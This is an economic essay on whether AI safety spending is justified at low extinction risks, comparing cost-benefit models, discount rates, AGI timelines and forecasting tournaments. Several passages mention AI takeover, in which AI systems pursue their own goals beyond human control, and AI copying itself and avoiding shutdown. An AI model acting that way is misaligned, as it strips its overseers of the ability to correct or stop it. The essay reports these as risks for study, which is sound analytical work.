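AI safety spending could still be worthwhile when the risk is below 2.4%, because Jones's assumption about its effectiveness is extremely pessimistic compared with the others in this debate. On his assumption, $31 trillion removes 0.25 percentage points of risk, so one point costs $124 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption implies $4 trillion a point, and Lifland's estimate for AI, adjusted from a 10% risk to a 1% risk, implies $300 billion. The correction makes spending look much worse,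 but a more optimistic assumption about safety research could more than reverse that effect.

### What Covid shows about willingness to pay

Jones defends his large numbers by pointing to the pandemic. Covid had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

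The comparison shows that rich societies will accept large economic losses to avoid a modest risk of death, but it is a poor guide to the size of an AI budget. Jones's budgets last ten years, and a loss of 4% of one year's GDP, spread over a decade, is 0.4% a year. The 0.3% is also Covid's toll despite the precautions, so dividing 4% by 0.3% does not give the loss people accepted for each death avoided. Jones notes that there is little sense that the 4% was the right amount.

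In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's work, Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but raises further doubts. She points out that neither Covid nor ordinary safety regulation involves extinction, so to use them Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. This assumption is natural on the present-person view, but voters may not share it. People who stayed at home during the pandemic also got much of the benefit themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that makes AI safer protects everyone, including countries that contributed nothing.

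Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer parallel. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, to lower the ten-year probability of a strike that wipes out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million Americans at risk, that implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. This is probably too low, because she includes asteroids that are just big enough to destroy a city and treats any that hit the United States as though they would kill the whole population. Leaving those out raises the value to about $1.2 million, still far below the official figure.

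A government that put this low a value on lives in every extinction risk would spend nothing on AI risk unless the risk were several times higher. But low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that low spending is right. Chevalier suggests that the public may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may be waiting for others to pay. She accepts that Jones's figures may be a good guide to what governments ought to spend if extinction is as bad as the sum of the deaths. Asteroid spending is better evidence of what governments will do than of what they ought to do, and even that evidence comes from one programme whose exact effect nobody knows.

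### Any spending and large spending

The cut-off in Jones's model is sharp because of the shape he chose for the risk function. The first dollar has a limited effect, and each of the next few hundred billion is almost as effective. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years removes only about 7% of the removable risk, so the last dollar still achieves about 93% as much as the first. This means that no amount of spending is worthwhile if the first dollar isn't, and that a very large budget is worthwhile if the first dollar comfortably is.

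In other models where the first safety measures have limited benefit, spending also stays at zero until a threshold is reached. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that defend their AI systems against hackers, a firm spends nothing on defence until the expected benefit of the first unit exceeds its cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe a society that makes no sacrifices for safety until it becomes rich enough, and then starts abruptly. They trace this to the limited benefit of the first safety measures. If there were no upper limit on the effect per dollar of the first small sacrifice, some spending would be worthwhile at any positive risk.

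No real dollar has unlimited effect, but early spending in a neglected field may be unusually productive because some important problems that are cheap to solve remain unsolved. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that in a field with many different problems, each doubling of total resources tends to produce about the same benefit. Raising resources from $100 million to $200 million would then achieve as much as raising them from $10 billion to $20 billion, so each added dollar at the lower level would do a hundred times as much good.

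Under this rule, the justified budget scales with the risk, so a tenth of the risk justifies a tenth of the budget and there is no single cut-off. Suppose that each doubling of the AI safety budget removes 1% of the original risk, a figure invented for this example. If the US government values 330 million lives at $7 million each and ignores delay, the last dollar of each budget is worth spending at the following levels of risk.

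| Total budget over the decade | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% |
| $10 billion | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% |
| $400 billion | 1.2% |
| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 9.3% |

The break-even risk for the largest budget is about 3,000 times that for the smallest. Under Jones's function, the risk needed to justify spending 1% of GDP a year is less than a tenth higher than the risk needed to justify spending a single dollar. So whether a low risk justifies spending on AI safety depends on the amount spent.

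Which curve is closer to the truth depends on how AI safety research responds to money, and there is little evidence on that. Cotton-Barratt's argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the hardest problems are not systematically the most valuable and that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. AI safety might well violate the second assumption, if everything depends on one method for keeping very capable systems under control. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the rule can fail near the beginning of a field, where it would do most to support small budgets.

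AI safety was still near its beginning a few years ago. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and another that only about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. They take this as evidence of colossal underinvestment. They calculate how much consumption society should give up each year, forever, to make a good outcome certain. That sets an upper limit on what safety could be worth, but the right budget also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk.

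Shulman and Thornley's estimate suggests how much more productive spending might be than Jones assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that the proposed $400 billion is about 0.064% of the world's consumption over the decade and would remove about 5.4% of the risk. In Jones's function, spending the same share of consumption removes only about 0.22% of the risk, or roughly one twenty-fourth as much. If AI safety spending were as effective as Shulman and Thornley expect their whole programme to be, the corrected cut-off would fall from 2.4% to about 0.1%. But most of that programme is pandemic defence, and AI research might not work as well.

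Some recent work assumes that safety efforts are far more productive still. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that can move computing power from its customers to safety research during an 18-month burst of rapid progress. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. Jones's baseline programme uses more than a year and a half of national output to remove a smaller share of the risk. Gan's figures come from a scenario built on judgments about risk and are no more measured than Jones's, but they suggest that redirecting a company's existing computers could reduce risk with far fewer resources than anything in Jones's model.

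For a government that counts only its living citizens, large budgets therefore stop being worthwhile at a much higher level of risk than small ones do. On the sliding scale above, a risk of 0.01% would justify spending about $3.3 billion over a decade, while 1% of GDP a year would be nearly a thousand times too much.

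## Why does it matter when the catastrophe would come?

Most of the break-even risks above concern a catastrophe within about ten years, but forecasters often give a probability for the whole period to 2100. By then, most people alive today will have died of other causes, the survivors will be old, and a government would discount the benefit of saving them over several more decades.

### Over one decade

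Over ten years, deaths from other causes make little difference. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 6.45% of Americans alive in 2025 will die of something else by 2035. They compared the number of Americans in 2025 with the projected number aged 10 or over in 2035. This probably understates the deaths, since the 2035 number includes people who immigrate after 2025. But even twice as many deaths would leave 87% of today's Americans alive.

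The survivors will also be ten years older. Shulman and Thornley account for both changes when they assign 80% of the life-years to Americans alive in 2025. The other 20% would go to children born after 2025, who will be a small part of the population but have the most years ahead of them.

Discounting has a larger effect, since ten years at 7% roughly halves the benefit and ten years at 3% takes off about a quarter.

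### The same risk in 2035 and in 2095

How much would people alive today gain from removing a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2035, compared with removing a 1% chance that it kills everyone in 2095?

The world's population is 8.3 billion in 2026, according to United Nations figures tabulated in Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*. If people everywhere die at the rate Shulman and Thornley estimate for Americans, 7.8 billion of those people will still be alive in 2035. At American life expectancies, the survivors would have roughly 40 years left on average.

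Anyone alive today who is still living in 2095 will be about 69 or older. Some 3.3 billion people are under 25 today, and hardly anyone older than that will live to see 2095. If half of the 3.3 billion do, there will be 1.65 billion survivors. That share is an assumption, but it is consistent with the Pew Research Center's projection of about 2.4 billion people aged 65 and over in 2100, which is a rough upper limit because it includes people born over the next nine years.

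These survivors would not have long left. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which uses American data for 2021, gives a man of 70 another 13.7 years and a woman of 70 another 16. At 75, the figures are 10.6 and 12.5. Many of the survivors would be older than that, so the example uses an average of 10 years. Major medical advances would raise both this average and the number of survivors.

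| | Extinction in 2035 | Extinction in 2095 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today who would die in it | 7.8 billion | 1.65 billion | 5 |
| Years each would lose | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected years saved by removing a 1% risk | 3.1 billion | 165 million | 19 |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year from 2025 | 2.3 billion | 21 million | 110 |
| The same, discounted at 7% a year from 2025 | 1.6 billion | 1.4 million | 1,100 |

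Over 70 years, a 3% discount rate divides a benefit by about 8 and a 7% rate divides it by about 114, so the choice of rate matters greatly for distant dates. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis dropped the 7% rate and lowered the 3% rate to 2%, which would divide a benefit by only 4 over 70 years. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts that the White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. The official rates are therefore 3% and 7% again.

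Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for discounting: money has other uses in the meantime, and people prefer benefits sooner. Someone who holds the present-person view on moral grounds might reject the second reason, since a year of life at 75 may matter as much to a person as a year at 30. Even without discounting, though, the later risk matters only a nineteenth as much.

This greatly changes the earlier results. At a 7% discount rate, Shulman and Thornley value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in a risk ten years away at $646 billion. The same cut in a risk 70 years away would be worth $11 billion to a country of 330 million people. If only a fifth of the people living then were already alive today, it would be worth about $2 billion to that fifth, far too little to justify a $400 billion programme. For the donor in the illustrative example, who compares AI safety with global health charities,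 the break-even risk rises from 2.5% to about 12%, even if the donor ignores how few years the survivors would have left.

The simplest present-person view also leaves out most of the people whom a catastrophe in 2095 would kill. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that world population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so more than 8 billion of the dead would be people not yet born today. Many people who care little about the far future would still find it hard to ignore those deaths. Anyone who counts everyone alive when the catastrophe happens would give the two dates about equal weight, apart from discounting.

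### What the date changes for a longtermist

For a longtermist, extinction is almost as bad if it comes 60 years later. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. Extinction in 2095 would then destroy about 6% less of the future than extinction in 2035. If humanity could last for the billion years that Parfit had in mind, the difference would be too small to matter.

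The later risk counts for slightly less, because something else might destroy humanity first. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war over the next 100 years. Even if every such event were existential, the chance of one between 2035 and 2095 would be about 11%. Longtermists also generally refuse to value future people's welfare less just because it comes later. Shulman and Thornley reflect this in a diagram of possible projects, where they discount the lives each project saves by date but don't discount reductions in existential risk this way.

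The two views differ most about the value of postponing a catastrophe. Delaying extinction from 2035 to 2095 would give people alive today about 95% of the years of life they would gain from preventing it, leaving aside what they might lose by waiting longer for the benefits of AI. Assuming a 1,000-year future, a longtermist would consider the delay only about 6% as valuable as prevention. Delay would be much more valuable to the longtermist if people used the extra time to make AI safe.

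Even for a longtermist, the date of a catastrophe affects when to spend money on preventing it. A fund that earns 3% a year above inflation grows almost sixfold in 60 years, and researchers in the 2080s would know much more about the systems they had to make safe. Both are reasons to deal with near dangers first and save some money for distant ones. But some research takes decades, and nobody knows the date in advance. Money saved for a late catastrophe is useless if the catastrophe comes early.

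### From a century's risk to a decade's

To use a forecast for 2100 in a calculation about the next ten years, we need to know how much of the risk falls in those years. The usual method assumes that the risk is the same in every decade. Let P be the probability of catastrophe over n decades, and let x be the probability in each decade, given that none has happened before. Humanity avoids catastrophe for the whole period with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, so

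x = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Shulman and Thornley used this formula to convert a 17% risk over ten decades into 1.85% a decade. The period from 2026 to the end of the century is about 7.4 decades, so a 1% risk by 2100 becomes about 0.14% a decade. Dividing the total risk by the number of decades gives almost the same answer when the risk is this small, but it gives too low a figure when the risk is large. A 50% risk by 2100 is 8.9% a decade, whereas simple division gives 6.8%.

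Assuming a constant rate makes little sense for AI, because the danger comes from systems more capable than today's. The risk should be low until such systems are close and then rise. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, but add that people will probably be better prepared by then.

A forecaster might put the risk at 1% by 2100 but place nine tenths of it after 2050. That leaves 0.1% for the next 24 years, or about 0.04% a decade, which is less than a third of what the constant rate implies. Another forecaster might also say 1% by 2100 but expect all of the danger within ten years, in which case the constant rate understates the risk this decade by a factor of seven.

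The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety breaks even for the US government if it cuts the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That cut is about 1.1% of the decade's risk at the constant rate, 3.7% if most of the danger comes after 2050, and only 0.15% if all of it comes this decade. Two people who agree about the risk this century can therefore disagree about whether to spend the money now.

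### When do people expect advanced AI?

Many forecasters tie the danger to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work at least as well as people. Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary by decades.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy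 on short-range questions, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' combined answers give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These dates are probably later than the ones that matter for safety. A developer might have a dangerous system before it sells one, or while the system still costs too much to meet the definition, and a panel could take some time to agree that AGI had arrived. The experts may also have underestimated how fast AI is progressing. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

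People who lead work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 of them answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Their definition of AGI was harder to meet in one way, because it included physical jobs. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI safety, so this group would probably give early dates even if the evidence were weak.

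The date matters a great deal to a government that counts only its living citizens. If the catastrophe came in 2050 instead of 2033, discounting alone would divide the value of preventing it by 1.7 at a 3% rate and by 3.2 at a 7% rate. More of those citizens would also have died of other causes by then.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, gave a much more urgent warning in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, and he thought much of the risk lay in the later part of the three years.

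A week later, Christiano told Patel in an interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports that his view changed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The expert panel had answered before those results came out.

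Christiano's numbers are for takeover rather than AI catastrophe. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world and people can no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but also that people might survive and lose control of their future. The present-person sum should therefore not treat his whole probability of takeover as a probability of 8 billion deaths.

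If a catastrophe came within three years, nearly everyone alive today would still be alive when it happened, and even a 7% discount rate would reduce the value of preventing it by less than a fifth. The timing would then give people alive today almost no reason to care less than longtermists about the deaths themselves. But a short deadline also limits what money can achieve. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results would save nobody from a catastrophe in 2029, however likely it was.

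## What probabilities do superforecasters and experts give, and how far can they be trusted?

People who agree that AI will outperform humans at most mental work this century can still differ more than a hundredfold on how likely it is to destroy humanity. The low estimates matter most for the present-person view, because they could remove its case for spending heavily on AI safety. The best-known low estimates come from superforecasters in a 2022 tournament.

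### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments because it wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

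Forecasting tournaments usually reward participants once the outcome is known. That doesn't work for questions about 2100, which is too far away, or about extinction, which would leave nobody to reward. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and the people whose predictions came closest scored highest. The hope is that careful people tend to converge on the truth, so predicting their answers is much like predicting what will happen. But if the whole group is wrong, the method rewards people for predicting the group's mistakes.

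For the two main questions about AI, participants estimated the probability that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period and the probability that it would cause extinction, which included any fall in world population below 5,000. The medians were as follows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
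| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These are the views of 2022. Participants made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The superforecasters placed more than nine tenths of the extinction risk, and about two thirds of the catastrophe risk, after 2050, when prevention would help people alive today least. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, their median estimate of the risk of extinction from all causes was 1%, compared with 6% among the experts.

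Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Excluding seven people who answered zero, 5% of participants put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below about one in a million, and another 5% put it above 37%.

The two sides argued about whether advanced AI would arrive and what it could do. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and that humans would defend themselves. Others answered that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or a technology not yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once.

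The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, though that second group contained only five people. If people who predict others' answers well also predict events well, the low numbers deserve extra weight. But there is good reason for caution because, as Hadshar points out, superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

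*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. This is plausible, but events were equally unlikely to embarrass the sceptics.

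### Why more argument changed little

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who thought the risk low, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who thought it high. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also paid for the project. Over eight weeks the two groups read, forecast, argued and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

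The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Their dates for powerful AI don't explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

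The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, although they said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that many large mammal species died out when humans reached their continents, and expected humanity to do badly once AI was much more capable than people.

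Disagreements like this are hard to settle with evidence that will arrive soon. The best question the two groups found was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would discover by 2030 that AI had capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, averaged over both possible answers. A surprising answer could move one side much further.

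The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very poor lives, and the concerned group gave 40%. Most of the difference was about timing, which matters far more on the present-person view than on the longtermist view.

### Forecasts from 2026

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel that had forecast AGI dates about an AI-caused catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

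The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the answers the experts gave without a scenario, and forecasts the institute collected from four leading AI models in September.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
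| AI models, no scenario | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The expert panel's 5% by 2100 is less than half of AI experts' 12% in the tournament, and closer to the superforecasters' 2.13%. The 12% came from 30 people in 2022, and the panel is a different group, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Something other than speed may explain part of the fivefold difference in risk between slow and rapid progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a forecast of what will happen if something is true doesn't tell us what that thing would cause. A world with rapid progress might also be one where companies are racing each other and cutting corners, so slowing AI down without ending the race might reduce the risk by much less than a factor of five.

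The AI models' higher estimates are a weak check on the human ones. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard forecasting test, but Alexander points out that the best human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating AI progress. The models have presumably also learned from the published human estimates, so their forecasts are not independent. Their forecasts for 2050 also differ, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

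Superforecasters on the panel think AI will probably cause serious harm by 2050. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by then, and the experts' median was 62%. Both groups thought that such an event, if one happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies roughly a one in three chance by that year.

People who lead work on AI safety give much higher numbers for this century. In the February 2026 survey of 59 of them, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Like this group's early dates for AGI, these numbers partly reflect who chooses such work. The organisers warned that the sample leans towards people who were already worried.

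Some skilled forecasters outside the tournament have also given high estimates, so a reader who wants to defer to good forecasters still has to decide which ones. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first.

### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with the forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI also beat expectations on three widely used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes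 a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

The experts were not better forecasters in general, and on questions in their own fields they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Expecting fast change made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

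A simple rule of predicting no change did better than individual forecasters from either group, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where assuming that little will change often works well. That assumption worked poorly for AI after 2022, and it might work poorly for the rest of the century.

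Later forecasts repeated the mistake. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those seven in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote about it in October. According to Alexander, as late as that summer the top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

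A forecaster who underestimates AI progress will probably underestimate the danger too, and a survey after the tournament allows a rough estimate of how much. The 78 superforecasters who took part gave a median probability of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and a median of 1% assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. If one person held both median views, they could give AGI by 2070 no more than about a 22% chance.

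Superforecasters on the 2026 panel expected AGI much sooner, with about a 40% chance by 2047. If that implies a 60% chance by 2070, and the risk of extinction given AGI by then is still the 1% from 2022, the overall risk of extinction by 2100 becomes about 0.6%, between two and three times the original figure. This is only a rough guide to the size of the correction, because the two surveys defined AGI differently and involved different groups.

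Most of the disagreement remains after this correction. In the same survey, the experts gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, six times the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters could be quite wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that even very capable systems would struggle to kill everyone, which benchmark results do little to test.

The accuracy study offers little help in choosing between the groups. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the first 38 short-run questions with that person's estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This also weakens the argument from reciprocal scoring, which would give the low estimates more weight because the people who best predicted others' forecasts favoured them.

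### How much the participants and the wording matter

How a question is asked can hugely change people's estimates of tiny probabilities. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed how they presented the question, including whether they asked for percentages or odds. Tournament participants are probably less suggestible than the public, but their background reading on AI listed earlier estimates, including one of 5%. This may have raised the estimates of both superforecasters and experts, though nobody knows by how much.

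The experts who finished the tournament may also be unrepresentative. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the organisers had struggled to recruit experts. An AI researcher who doesn't take extinction seriously has little reason to spend months forecasting it. This is a good reason to suspect that the 12% and 3% medians are higher than the typical AI researcher's estimates in 2022.

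However, concern extends beyond people who volunteer for such projects. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But people can want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer that survey too.

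In the 2023 project, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The concerned participants might have changed their forecasts more if they had worked as long as the sceptics. They may also have needed less time because they already knew the subject, whereas many superforecasters were learning it. Critics of the 2022 tournament have complained that its superforecasters knew too little about AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million.

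The biggest problem is that nobody has a track record on questions like these, and more effort and better recruitment would not solve it. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a long list of unrelated events that really have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 happens and the forecaster still looks right. For the first 300, that chance is about 5%. So even a forecaster with a good record on ordinary questions can be wrong by a factor of ten about very unlikely events, and an error of that size can decide whether spending on AI safety is justified.

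The high estimates have no better foundation. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as recently calling a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, since we can observe them and might learn something from them about larger ones. The next large batch of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

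The evidence so far supports doubling or tripling the superforecasters' 2022 estimates to account for their mistakes about AI progress, but not replacing them with the experts' estimates. The experts were no more accurate overall and were probably more worried than their colleagues. The true risk could still be far higher or lower than either group's estimates.

### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

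The published estimates differ partly because they describe different events. In the 2023 project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year or fewer than 1 million people alive. That would exclude a case where AI systems seized power but kept a billion people alive and ran a booming economy. Bostrom's broader definition and the question that the safety leaders answered would both include it if humanity had permanently lost its potential.

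Some of those leaders drew the distinction themselves. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Other researchers who expect a takeover have guessed that it would kill about half of the people then alive and have about a one-in-four chance of eventually leading to extinction. If the leaders' 25% were entirely a risk of takeover, that guess would imply about a 6% risk of extinction. This is much closer than 25% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, but still some 16 times as high.

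The choice of event affects the sceptics' numbers as well. The institute also asked the 2023 groups how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1%, about eight times the 0.12% for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant said 32%. With today's population, 60% is about 5 billion people, the same cut-off that Shulman and Thornley use, so the sceptics' 0.12% would be the wrong number to put into a calculation like Shulman and Thornley's.

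Even if the superforecasters are right, 0.38% understates the relevant risk on either view. A calculation for people alive today should also count disasters that kill billions but leave survivors. The 2.13% figure includes these, but it also includes much smaller disasters that kill just over a tenth of humanity. Longtermists should add the chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which neither of the tournament's AI questions covered.

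## If the superforecasters are right, what would each view fund?

Suppose the superforecasters' median is correct, and AI has a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. At a constant rate over the 7.4 decades left in the century, that is about 0.05% a decade, or 1 in 2,000. The median is a better number to test than any one person's answer, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that, on resolved questions, group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters.

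### Three tests at a risk of 0.38%

At a risk of 0.05%, Jones's model gives a budget of zero. The risk would have to exceed 0.24% to justify any spending under his published formula, or 2.4% when every year's costs are included.

The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI safety could still pass a cost-benefit test. Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans, so a 0.05% risk amounts to 165,000 expected American deaths over the decade. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% for ten years, removing the whole risk would be worth $587 billion. About $470 billion of that would go to Americans already alive. Counting only them, the programme pays for itself if it removes 2.1% of the decade's risk. If the disaster killed only 5 billion people and all Americans were counted, not just those already alive, the figure would be 3.1%.

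The same money compares poorly with a donation to global health charities. In the illustrative example, $1 billion removes one thousandth of the risk that AI kills everyone now alive. If that risk is 0.38%, each life saved costs about $33,000, more than six times the $5,000 those charities need to save one. The $33,000 figure is too low, because the superforecasters placed more than nine tenths of the extinction risk after 2050, when many people alive today will have died. The earlier estimates imply that roughly 3.7 billion of today's people would still be living in 2075. If the catastrophe came then, each life saved would cost about $70,000.

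A $10 billion programme that removed 2.1% of the decade's risk would meet the government's standard for spending, but it would save only about 84,000 lives worldwide, at $119,000 each. To match the charities' cost per life saved, it would have to remove half of the risk.

The first two tests disagree because Jones assumes that small budgets achieve very little. In his model, spending can remove only half of the risk, and $10 billion spread over a decade removes only about 0.02% of that half, or about 0.01% of the total. At Shulman and Thornley's prices, that reduction is worth about $50 million. It would have to be nearly 200 times larger to pass the government's test.

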